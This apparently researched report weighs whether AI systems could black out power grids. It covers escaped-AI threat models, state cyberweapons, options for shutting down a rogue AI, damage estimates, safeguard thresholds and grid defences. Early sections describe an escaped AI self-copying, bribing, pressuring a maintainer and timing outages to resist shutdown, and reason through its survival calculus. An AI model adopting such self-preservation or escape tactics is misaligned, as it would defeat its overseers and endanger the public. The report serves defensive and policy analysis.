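In two of the other scenarios, an AI does copy itself out of its developer's control. In one it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve its work, and in the other it helps terrorists make biological weapons. Neither involves the grid. The twelve scenarios show only what writers have imagined, but those who described an escaped AI's plans in detail did not include an attack on the grid.

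### Outages that would help the AI

An AI that could cut the power might gain more by threatening to do it. Criminals already make money by disrupting companies and offering to stop, so extortion works at the scale of one plant. Threatening a whole region is harder because the AI would have to reveal that it exists and prove that it has access, and the proof would help defenders find and close that access. People might also doubt that it would black out its own computers. The threat would be most credible against a country where the AI had no copies of itself.

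It might instead cause small outages to slow down the people trying to remove it. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 did something similar when they jammed a call centre and shut off backup power to servers. An outage on local lines can affect one district and leave computers elsewhere running. A few hours of confusion could be enough to finish copying a mid-sized model over a fast connection. But responders often have generators, and an unexplained outage attracts investigators.

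An escaped AI with copies abroad would depend even less on the grid it attacked. A blackout in one American interconnection would not spread to the others, let alone to another continent. In a test by Palisade Research, a model copied itself across three continents, though only to easy targets. Data centres also commonly keep generators with a day or two of fuel, enough to keep a copy running through a short outage but not a long one.

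An AI could value survival even if its goal has nothing to do with survival, because it can't pursue any goal once people switch it off. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives this as a reason a model might flee its developer. But survival would give it a reason to attack the grid only if an outage improved its chance of staying on. Suppose a hidden copy has a 90 percent chance of still running in a month if it leaves the grid alone, and a 50 percent chance if it causes a blackout, because people would then hunt for it. It should stay quiet. If responders have already found it, though, an outage that delays them might raise its chance from 5 percent to 20 percent.

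These numbers are invented, but if an AI reasons at all like this, the danger to the grid is highest when people are about to shut the AI down. Responders should therefore warn grid operators before they act against a large escaped system. A warning does little harm if the AI turns out to have no access to the grid.

### AI systems that people aim at infrastructure

The objection that an AI would not attack a grid it needs hardly applies when a government runs the AI at home and chooses a target abroad. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and may lose control of them. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

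Dubber and Lazar argue that such weapons would be aimed at electricity, fuel and water partly because states already threaten these services to put pressure on opponents. A state might also want a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that would retaliate even if an enemy had killed the state's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and they expect states to rush such systems into use before testing them properly.

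They argue that the weapon is feasible by going through a standard seven-step description of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to doing the intended damage. They say AI tools could already do six of the steps alone or nearly so, but that reliable decision-making in the last step was "a technical possibility" and not yet a fact. Agents have since come closer to this in AISI's tests. Those that solved Zero Energy planned a whole operation without a prepared route, though in a simulation with no human defenders or industrial equipment.

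Their account of losing control depends on a weapon that could split its weights among many hacked machines and repair itself when defenders remove some of them. They concede that slow and unreliable connections between the machines would limit such a system, but call this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. Palisade Research's replication experiment copied complete models to single servers, which is much easier.

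The argument about motive also has a gap, because a state that wants to threaten infrastructure may not want software to decide when to strike. Volt Typhoon appears to have kept its access for years without using it, as one would expect of a government that wants to make that decision itself. An automatic weapon could start a war by mistake. A dead hand, meaning a weapon set to retaliate automatically, deters only opponents who know about it, and no state has announced one.

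In 2017 the malware NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military, spread beyond its targets in Ukraine to companies around the world. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage from NotPetya and another worm of that year, WannaCry, at more than $14 billion, although neither could adapt to the systems it reached. Neither is known to have caused a blackout. A state's AI weapon could also spread beyond its targets without trying to escape.

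Dubber and Lazar argue that software, unlike a drone, needs no fuel or ammunition and so can keep doing harm indefinitely. But an AI weapon needs processors and electricity. If it is cut off from its makers and running on hacked machines in the country it attacks, the objection that it needs the grid still applies.

### How an escaped AI compares with human attackers

| | State group | Criminal group | Escaped AI |
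|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fears retaliation | Fears arrest, wants payment | Has little to lose except its copies |
| Attribution | Can take months | Often claims its own attacks | May look like either of the others |
| Operators at once | Limited by trained staff | Limited by trained staff | Limited by computing power |
| Speed | Months of preparation | Often days or weeks | Hours in a simulated office network, unknown against a real grid |
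| Physical presence | Spies, soldiers, missiles | Local accomplices | None, unless it deceives or pays people |
| Eviction | Returns with stolen logins | Usually moves on to another victim | Can return from any surviving copy |

Governments can threaten to punish a state or a gang, but their main threat against an escaped AI would be to switch it off. Responders would be trying to do that anyway, so the threat gives it no reason to hold back. Some hostile states may have spared foreign grids out of fear of retaliation. Defenders can't count on that restraint from an escaped AI, so they need protections that don't depend on deterrence.

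*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's security advisers during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power systems. The question of who was attacking came up in all four. Participants who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If the culprit was an escaped AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government could not easily deter China and seek its help at the same time.

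The exercises were designed to make the culprit unclear, so they aren't evidence of how long identifying an attacker would take in practice. Britain and the EU took about seven months to name a culprit for the Polish attack. A state could also falsely claim that its AI had escaped. Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and one was hardening critical infrastructure. Developers could help identify the culprit by keeping records of what their agents do and sharing them quickly with victims.

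An AI can run many copies of itself, each working as a separate operator. About 700 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, whereas the intruders in Ukraine in 2015 needed several people to open breakers at three companies. But the July agents ran in OpenAI's data centres. An escaped model running on a few stolen processors could run far fewer, while a state directing its own AI could run many. In either case, grid operators could lose several sites at once. The N−1 rule prepares them to lose one line or plant, and a utility with two field crews cannot visit ten substations at the same time. Operators need to practise losing several sites in the same minute and decide beforehand which ones the crews would restore first.

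An AI attacker's speed would matter most during preparation, before anything breaks. The intruders in Ukraine may have spent six months preparing, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to gain control of AISI's hardest simulated network. Taking ten days to detect an attacker that fast would be too slow. Utilities would need a person or software able to disconnect a suspicious machine at any hour. Nobody has measured how quickly an AI could learn what the equipment at a real substation does, and that part might still take weeks.

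An escaped AI cannot cut a fence, swap a device or fire a missile. It also cannot reach hand-operated switches that connect to no network, so these switches protect better against an escaped AI than against a state. The AI could try to get people to act for it, as an agent did in AISI's tests when it pressured a software maintainer. A control room can guard against this by confirming any unusual instruction by phone, on a number it already holds, before acting on it.

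Removing an escaped AI from a single utility would be much like removing human intruders. Staff would close accounts, replace passwords and rebuild machines from clean backups. But copies of the AI elsewhere could easily try again, and Dubber and Lazar warn that defenders could never be sure they had found the last one. They also doubt that network traffic would reveal the copies, because thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without timely detection. That is a good reason to doubt that defenders would notice the weights being moved, but the computing a copy needs could still reveal it. Even so, utilities should assume that the attacker will return. Before reconnecting the rebuilt machines, they should fix the weakness it used.

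### Could people cut the power or the internet to stop it?

The simplest way to stop an AI system is for the owner of its computers to switch them off. Cutting the building's grid supply is less effective because its generators would start. Stopping the system might then take the owner's cooperation or a blackout that outlasts the generators' fuel.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer of RAND considered a far worse case, in which an AI has spread or will soon spread around the world, threatens people on a large scale and may be able to function without human maintainers. No such AI exists. He looked only at measures that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. He listed what would have to be true for each measure to work, but gave no probabilities or cost estimates.

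The most drastic attack would be a series of nuclear explosions high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could induce damaging voltages in electronics, up to about 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long. Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows reduce the field about tenfold. Only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion would receive a field near full strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

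Data centres are among the buildings most likely to withstand the pulse, while long power lines collect much more of its energy. The attack might therefore do more damage to the grid than to the computers it was meant to destroy. Both the AI and everyone else would lose power, but an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable and considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

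Shutting down the internet would be hard, though it would not require nuclear weapons. It has few central points, and many companies in many countries control the routes between its parts. Physically disconnecting it would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, plus satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks this could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

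He finds it more practical to shut down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But the names exist mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI's spread. People would then have to find and delete its copies without the internet, while industrial control systems, banks and emergency services were also losing their connections.

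The last option is to send other AI programs after the escaped one, either to use up the computing power it needs or to delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, partly because the defenders' programs could use whole data centres, while the escaped AI would have to find computers wherever it could. The idea is still speculative, and a program independent enough to defeat the escaped AI might also be hard to control.

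Vermeer finds that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide. That finding is much weaker evidence about an AI with a few copies in known places, which he did not analyse. He suggests that authorities who know where an AI is running might cut power to a group of data centres or to a region. That would probably do less harm than his global options, but a regional cut would deliberately black out everyone who lives there.

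Whether people could act that early depends on how control is lost. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to happen gradually, which would leave time for local measures. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He argues that the impossible cases call for immediate investment in resilience, to leave an AI far less to attack.

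Governments could also leave the internet running and disconnect the infrastructure from it. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to do this, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or how best to disconnect them. They also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down selected systems and would need the cooperation of the companies that build and run them.

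## How large a blackout could an AI-run attack cause?

The largest confirmed blackout caused by hackers, in Ukraine in 2015, cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours. Matthew van der Merwe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage to the United States. That figure matters in practice because OpenAI's safety rules track AI abilities that could cause more damage than that, as Halstead and Righetti note in a companion report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026).

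Van der Merwe analyzes misuse, in which people use AI to attack the grid. Most of his analysis also applies to an AI system acting for itself, because it would face the same grid.

### What $100 billion of damage means

If 100 million people lose power for seven days, the outage totals 16.8 billion person-hours. At $100 billion, that is about $6 per person-hour, or $1,000 per person for the week. The American economy produces roughly $10 per person per hour, so the estimate equals a little over half of the affected area's normal output.

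The 2003 blackout seems to have had a similar cost per person per hour. Knake reports that it cost $4 to $10 billion. At $6 an hour, that implies the fifty million people affected went without power for 13 to 33 hours on average, which fits an outage that ended within a day or two for most of them.

Each hour without power would probably cost more as a blackout went on. After an afternoon without power, people catch up on much of the work and shopping they missed. After several days, backup generators run out of fuel and some towns lose their water. The $100 billion figure also leaves out deaths. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so fewer than 10,000 deaths would double the total.

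Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the comparison used. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, estimates the cost of the scenario in which the security AI locks administrators out as if Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had hit the whole United States. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87 percent of the island's annual output. It closed ports and left people without electricity for months, as such an AI might, but it also destroyed buildings and power lines that a software attack would leave standing.

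The 2015 Ukrainian attack was much smaller. The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US government programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment. They cut off 225,000 customers, or perhaps 560,000 people, since a customer is an account and usually a household. An outage of three to six hours for that many people would total 1.7 to 3.4 million person-hours. The American scenario is 5,000 to 10,000 times larger, which is why GovAI puts it four orders of magnitude above any grid cyberattack on record. Even the attack that Ukraine stopped in April 2022 would have totalled only 12 million person-hours if it had cut off two million people for six hours.

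The American blackout would affect about 180 times as many people as the Ukrainian one and last roughly 30 to 55 times as long. An attacker might find it easier to cut power to many people than to keep it off, because a cascade can spread an outage on its own, as happened in 2003. In the Ukrainian attacks for which outage lengths are public, crews restored power within hours.

### Other estimates

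Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a larger scenario with Cambridge researchers in 2015. In it, hackers attack power generators and black out fifteen states and Washington, D.C., Knake writes. The blackout leaves 93 million people without power and costs $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. These costs include damaged equipment, lost sales and disrupted supply chains. Ports shut, water pumps stop and deaths rise.

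GovAI and the Lloyd's and Cambridge study assume about the same number of people without power. At $6 per person-hour, though, a loss of $243 billion would mean an average outage of about 18 days, and $1 trillion about 75 days. Lloyd's and Cambridge must therefore have assumed a longer outage than GovAI, counted more kinds of loss, or both. SecurityWeek reports that insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion. That is less than a tenth of the losses, so most of the cost would fall on households, companies and the government.

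Lloyd's gave its scenario a return period of 200 years, or a 0.5 percent chance in any year, and called it technologically possible but not necessarily likely, according to Fortune (2015). The figure is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is, because Lloyd's probably wrote the scenario to fit the rule that European insurers must hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss. The scenario also predates capable AI agents by years.

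Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled much smaller grid attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Two of their nine scenarios concern power grids, and both assume attackers with the resources of a state such as Iran or North Korea. In one, the attackers disrupt a utility with about 500,000 customers, and in the other they cause a 3 to 5 GW outage that affects about a million customers. Even if those million customers, perhaps 2.5 million people, had no power for a week, the damage would be about $2.5 billion at $6 per person-hour.

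For each scenario, the model calculates expected damage by multiplying the number of groups that would try an attack, how often each tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. AI can raise all four numbers, and if each rose by half, expected damage would be about five times as high. The AI systems available at the time already increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

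Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their methods explain why. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios. The team used language models to produce estimates at scale, and one expert checked the answers for implausible values. Both the experts and the models worked from AI scores on two sets of hacking tasks, which are weak evidence of whether an AI system could handle unfamiliar equipment at many sites at once.

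The most alarming recent estimate concerns grid batteries. *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as 'billion-dollar-blackouts' loom* (Batteries International, 2026) reports that the security firm Centrii sees a 92 percent probability of a major cyberattack on grid batteries within five years, with the danger beginning as early as 2027. Centrii estimates that 30 million people in Texas could lose power, at a cost of $12 to $65 billion. At $6 per person-hour, that cost implies an outage of 3 to 15 days.

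A 92 percent chance over five years is about 40 percent a year, which is very high for an event with no precedent. Centrii also has a commercial interest in alarming battery owners. Texas is a reasonable choice, though, because its grid is small and separate.

The table puts these cases on one scale. Asterisks mark figures calculated at $6 per person-hour.

| Case | People without power | Person-hours | Damage |
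|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 560,000 | 1.7–3.4 million | $10–20 million* |
| Larger grid scenario of Murray and colleagues, if it lasted a week | About 2.5 million | 420 million | $2.5 billion* |
| North America, 2003 (no attacker) | 50 million | 0.7–1.7 billion* | $4–10 billion |
| Centrii's estimate for Texas | 30 million | 2–11 billion* | $12–65 billion |
| GovAI | 100 million | 16.8 billion | $100 billion |
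| Lloyd's and Cambridge | 93 million | 41–168 billion* | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |

### What an attacker would need

Van der Merwe examines two ways to black out 100 million people for a week. An attacker could physically damage critical grid equipment, so that power cannot return until crews repair or replace it. Or an attacker could trigger a cascading blackout and then stop operators from restarting the grid.

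Damage to large transformers would last long enough to cause a prolonged blackout, but no known cyberattack has done such damage. A cascading blackout takes fewer failures to start, but the attacker would then have to stop operators from restoring power for days after they discover the attack.

Knake mentions a scenario in which losing just nine transformers causes widespread outages. GovAI estimates that keeping 100 million people without power for a week would require hitting dozens to hundreds of targets. That is a much larger task than starting a wide outage, because a grid can often route power around missing equipment once operators have restarted it.

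GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either path. Destructive computer worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves, do seem to have one. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hard part is writing an exploit, a piece of code that uses a software flaw, powerful enough to take over millions of computers without anyone clicking on anything. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the NSA had developed. Within two months other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively.

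No similar leak would make a week-long national blackout possible. An attacker would need to break into company networks, reach the control equipment, understand what it does at each site, and prepare the attacks to take effect at about the same time. A tool that made one of these tasks easy would leave the others as hard as before.

Van der Merwe concludes that the limiting factor is operational capacity, the ability to carry out many different, coordinated actions against many targets at once. Halstead and Righetti use RAND's scale of operational capacity. Their numbers of actors are rough and come from their own small survey.

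| Level | Comparable to | Budget | Example | Actors whose limit this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some training, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| 2 | One skilled person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100–1,000 |
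| 4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Iran, North Korea | 10–50 |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

An attack on many targets is also harder to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker prepares at 60 sites for six months, and that each site has a 2 percent chance per month of noticing. The chance that none notices is 0.98^360, or less than one in a thousand. For a single site, it would be 89 percent. But one discovery ruins the whole plan only if the victim recognises it as an attack and others hear about it quickly. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant did not recognise the attack there.

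GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Reports from 2026 suggest the same. According to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, the US military's Cyber Command reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela in January to support the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have". Nobody has published technical evidence of how large the outage was or how much of it hackers caused. If the reports are right, the US used its ability to cut power for a limited purpose during a military operation.

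### Could many copies of an AI supply the missing capacity?

Operational capacity has so far come from people, but AI agents can now do some of the same work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes an attacker who is technically skilled and limited mainly by a shortage of human labour. If would-be attackers of the grid fit that description, agents would remove their main obstacle.

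The arithmetic supports this view. RAND's level 4 is 100 people working for a year, or roughly 200,000 hours. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face could work that many hours in twelve days if they ran around the clock. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardest network cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, 200,000 hours would cost about $2.2 million, well within a level 4 budget.

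Agents have also shown some ability to coordinate. During the Hugging Face attack, they did so on their message board without being instructed to. Copies of one model don't need to be recruited or trained, and once one copy learns how a type of device works, it can send that information to all the others.

Speed would also help an attacker hide. If agents prepared the 60 sites in a week instead of six months, the chance that nobody noticed would rise from less than 0.1 percent to about 74 percent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that future AI systems could conduct entire attacks at machine speed and scale. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) draws on seven former officials and security experts, several of whom pointed to utilities as a weak spot. It argues that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises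 just by speeding up and multiplying the tools attackers already have.

But counting hours probably overstates what agents add. RAND's level 4 includes human spies, physical operations, legal cover and the interception of communications, and more copies of a model don't provide any of these. An agent working faster may also be easier to notice. If working faster made the attackers ten times as likely to be noticed at each site, the chance of hiding at all 60 for a week would fall to about 3.5 percent. Astra's scores on evading detection were barely better than its predecessor's.

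Failed attempts also matter more in an attack on a grid than in ordinary crime. The labour-limited attacker in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* wants money, and can fail at 99 companies and still profit from the hundredth. An attacker who wants a week-long blackout has to succeed at a large share of the targets, and every failed attempt might warn the rest. *Tipping the Scales* also argues that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI across all their systems, while attackers can concentrate on one part. That argument is weaker here, because an attacker who needs dozens of utilities cannot pick only the worst-defended one.

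Copies of one model also share their mistakes. If Astra is wrong about how a certain kind of protective relay behaves, all 700 copies will probably be wrong about it, whereas a team of engineers might include somebody who knows better. This makes the outcome harder to predict, because a method that fails at one site for this reason would fail everywhere it was tried, while one that works could succeed at every site with similar equipment. An attacker has fewer separate problems to solve when sites share a supplier or a network, as the Polish wind farm and heat plant did.

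There is little direct evidence of what AI agents can do to industrial equipment. The first model to complete AISI's Cooling Tower test faced no defenders, and the July agents attacked a single company. No published test has required agents to take over several defended sites and act at all of them at once.

An escaped AI on stolen processors could hardly run 700 copies of a model as skilled as Astra, and a state that could run them would risk retaliation. The most worrying case is a large group of agents still running in their developer's data centre, as in July. Until somebody stopped the run, they would have plenty of computing power, and the threat of punishment would not deter them.

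An outage that affects one city or region for some hours is plausible today, because people caused such outages in Ukraine without AI. A repeat of the 2003 blackout is harder to judge. An attacker would have to cause the right failures when the grid was already weak, but the outage would then spread mostly on its own. Leaving 100 million people without power for a week would require agents to do several things that nobody has yet seen them do, while operators kept working to restore the grid. Van der Merwe's analysis suggests that this is unlikely with today's systems. The analysis is less reassuring about later systems, because agents are improving quickly at the kind of work that makes up operational capacity.

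### Which level of damage should trigger safeguards?

AI developers use damage thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A company chooses a level of harm, works out which abilities would let someone cause it, and tests its models for those abilities. If a model has them, the company restricts access or adds other protections.

There is little agreement on how much damage counts as catastrophic. Halstead and Righetti contrast OpenAI's threshold of $100 billion with the $1 billion in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, objected that today's cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than the study's "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. That participant expected attacks by AI agents to be big and probably impossible to stop completely, but "likely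 recoverable if we prepare". A yearly total doesn't measure the severity of a single disaster, though, because millions of small frauds can add up to $20 billion without any of them overwhelming the people who have to respond.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion blackout is a poor trigger for costly safeguards against that specific scenario. Van der Merwe argues that an AI system that enabled less skilled attackers to cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may not need AI's help, and fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside active conflict, so it is unclear whether better AI would make them more likely to attack.

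Halstead and Righetti's findings on worms support the claim about less skilled attackers. They estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, and AI would have only one main technical bottleneck to remove for a worm. In 2025, they asked experts and forecasters to consider a future in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the necessary exploits. The median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack within a year roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. But a developer that tested whether its model could help hackers write these exploits would probably have reason to add safeguards long before the model could help a small group black out half the East Coast.

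OpenAI based its "Critical" rating for its Astra models on their general hacking skill and did not require evidence that they could threaten a power grid.

The argument is weaker for states at level 4. They may lack the capacity for a $100 billion attack today, and some have less to lose from retaliation than China. Iran-linked hackers were disrupting American water systems in 2026. A model that moved such a state up a level could raise the risk considerably. Tests for worm-writing or general hacking might not detect the change, because the ability the state gained would be coordination across many sites.

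Van der Merwe suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold, because attacks of that size look qualitatively easier. At $6 per person-hour, a $10 billion blackout would leave ten million people without power for a week, or fifty million for about a day and a half. The second is close to the 2003 blackout. An attacker could cause it by triggering a cascade, without having to sustain the outage for days.

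More models would cross a lower threshold, so developers would restrict them earlier, and the restrictions would also affect defenders who want to use those models to find flaws in their own networks. The safeguards might do little against well-resourced states, which could build their own models. But an attacker who could cause a $100 billion blackout could almost certainly cause a $10 billion one, so tests designed for the smaller attack should also identify models capable of the larger one, whereas tests designed only for the larger attack could miss a model that makes a repeat of the 2003 blackout possible.

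## What would keep an intruder away from the equipment, or limit what it can break?

Grid operators now have to keep out software as well as people. In 2026 attackers increasingly used ARTEX and similar programs, which let a language model carry out the stages of a break-in by itself. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many incidents involving these programs at American government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, the programs use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. Defences that make a break-in impossible therefore still work, but those that only make it tedious are worth less, because a program can keep going through steps that would wear a person down.

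Much of the advice is old. *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls* (Lee and Conway, 2022), a paper for the training institute SANS, recommends five measures based on a study of real attacks on industrial companies: a response plan written for the plant, a network that is easy to defend, monitoring inside the control network, secure remote access, and fixing software flaws in order of risk. Peter Haigh's December 2026 advice for the NCSC overlaps with much of this. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new but said it was newly urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

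### Taking equipment off the internet

The cheapest defence is to make equipment unreachable from the internet. Haigh told organisations to remove internet access from every system that does not need it, record which systems stay connected and who owns them, and put those behind a login system or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for registered users. If the controller at the Aliquippa pumping station had not had a public address, the hackers who took it over in 2023 could not have reached it over the internet.

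Disconnecting equipment from the internet makes it less convenient to use, because a technician who used to check a pump from a phone has to log in through the VPN or drive out. Finding the exposed devices can be harder than disconnecting them, because a contractor may have fitted a mobile modem years ago without telling anyone. Utilities can look for such devices by scanning their own addresses from outside, as attackers do. According to ITPro, the NCSC's annual report found that the energy sector still has many old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet.

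Small utilities used to have some protection because they didn't interest skilled attackers. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that such attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else got only crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough to use on small organisations too, studying their old software and forgotten web pages. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", or removing every connection, feature and long-lived password that nobody can justify keeping.

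Taking a device offline should protect it well against a tireless attacker, because skill and patience don't help if no message can reach the device. It doesn't stop an intruder who enters through office email and works inwards from there.

### Logins and suppliers

AI makes guessing passwords easier. Claude's attempts in Monterrey failed, but an attacker who repeats them at a thousand utilities will probably succeed at some. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC found that the new attack tools mostly rely on easy openings such as default or leaked logins and badly configured systems.

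Haigh recommended passkeys where possible. A passkey is a secret that stays on the user's device. The device proves that it holds the secret by signing a fresh challenge from the genuine website. An agent therefore has no password to guess, however long it keeps trying, and a fake website gets nothing it can reuse. Passkeys do not help if the intruder already controls a computer where an employee has logged in.

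Many controllers are too old to support these protections. In October 2026 the NSA published guidance on zero trust, which means continuously checking every user and device. The agency conceded that older industrial equipment may not support the usual controls, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. Utilities can get around this by putting one modern computer in front of the old equipment and making everyone log in there. They also need a sealed emergency login, because an operator who loses a security key during a storm must still be able to open a breaker.

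Suppliers are a particular problem because turbine makers and software firms often keep permanent remote access to fix faults quickly. Lee and Conway advise listing every such connection, opening it only on demand, and routing it through an intermediate computer where staff can monitor it. A utility could also fit a physical switch that an operator turns on for each repair, so that an intruder with a stolen supplier login would also need to persuade someone in the control room. This would slow urgent repairs, since the operator would have to confirm who is calling.

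### Dividing the network

Segmentation limits what an intruder can reach after logging in. A typical utility puts its office computers in one zone and its control systems in another, with a buffer zone between them for the few servers that both sides use. Firewalls let through only approved connections. The smaller Polish heat plant lacked such a barrier on one side, because the private mobile network it shared with a wind farm did not separate its members from one another.

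Separating networks takes constant upkeep, because every new meter or supplier needs another exception and people rarely remove old ones. Even specialists make mistakes. On AISI's Zero Energy test network, a misconfigured router let the AI models pose as machines inside the network and reach services that should have been blocked.

In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra typically got past the network's divisions within about 15 hours, so software segmentation alone probably delays a capable agent more than it stops one. Utilities can lengthen the delay by using separate accounts for the control network, so that an administrator password from the office doesn't work there.

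### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway replaces the firewall with hardware that only lets data flow from the control side to the office side. A transmitter on the control side turns data into light, and a receiver on the office side turns the light back into data. The office side has no transmitter, so an attacker who controls every office computer still can't send a command through the gateway. Software on the office side keeps a current copy of the plant's readings for managers and engineers.

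The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for nuclear plants calls for data to flow only one way, out of their most critical networks. This defence should hold against any attacker who has only software, including an escaped AI. It also blocks useful traffic, so suppliers cannot log in, and staff have to bring in software updates by another route, which an attacker might use too.

A one-way gateway suits only some parts of the grid. A substation has to accept commands from the control room, and balancing authorities send new signals to power plants every few seconds, so those links must work in both directions. A utility can still put a one-way gateway between the control room and the office, because most traffic there only needs to flow from the control room to the office.

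### Do air gaps work?

An air gap is the complete absence of a network connection. Critics object, with good evidence, that air gaps fail in practice. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges, probably on USB sticks, even though their control network had no internet connection. Companies also tend to reconnect isolated equipment for convenience, and few owners check every cable, modem and visiting laptop that could link a plant to another network.

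Because of this objection, a utility should not rely on an air gap it has not tested, but separation still hinders an AI agent by preventing it from experimenting on the equipment. The models that solved Zero Energy relied on experiments. Malicious software that crosses a real gap on a USB stick can't report back, so its makers must know in advance what the plant contains. Stuxnet's makers did, but only after a great deal of intelligence work.

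An AI agent could experiment behind an air gap only if a model ran there, and control networks rarely have processors that could run a capable one. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve. For now, a one-way gateway removes much of the reason to bridge the gap, because it sends managers the data they need. Equipment that can survive a false command matters more, because it still helps when the gap fails.

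### Watching inside the control network

Lee and Conway found that 60 to 95 percent of the guidance in the best-known security frameworks is about keeping intruders out. Many organisations spend as little as 5 percent of their security resources on detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. This is a poor balance for control systems, where an intruder often needs no software flaw because the equipment has to accept commands to open a valve or a breaker, and the intruder can send the same commands.

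An antivirus program would not flag such a command. Monitoring has to detect that the wrong machine sent it, or that it makes no sense for the process. This is easier on control networks because their traffic is so regular. If an engineer's workstation starts reading every controller at night, someone should find out why. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that after the Monterrey break-in, Dragos urged utilities to watch traffic between machines within the control network, as well as traffic entering or leaving it.

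Intruders usually need time inside a system before they can do serious damage. According to Lee and Conway, taking over one engineering workstation in a well-designed plant is not normally enough. The intruder must also learn from it how to change a controller's instructions, and then understand the physical process well enough to predict the effect. Each step produces activity that a monitoring system could detect.

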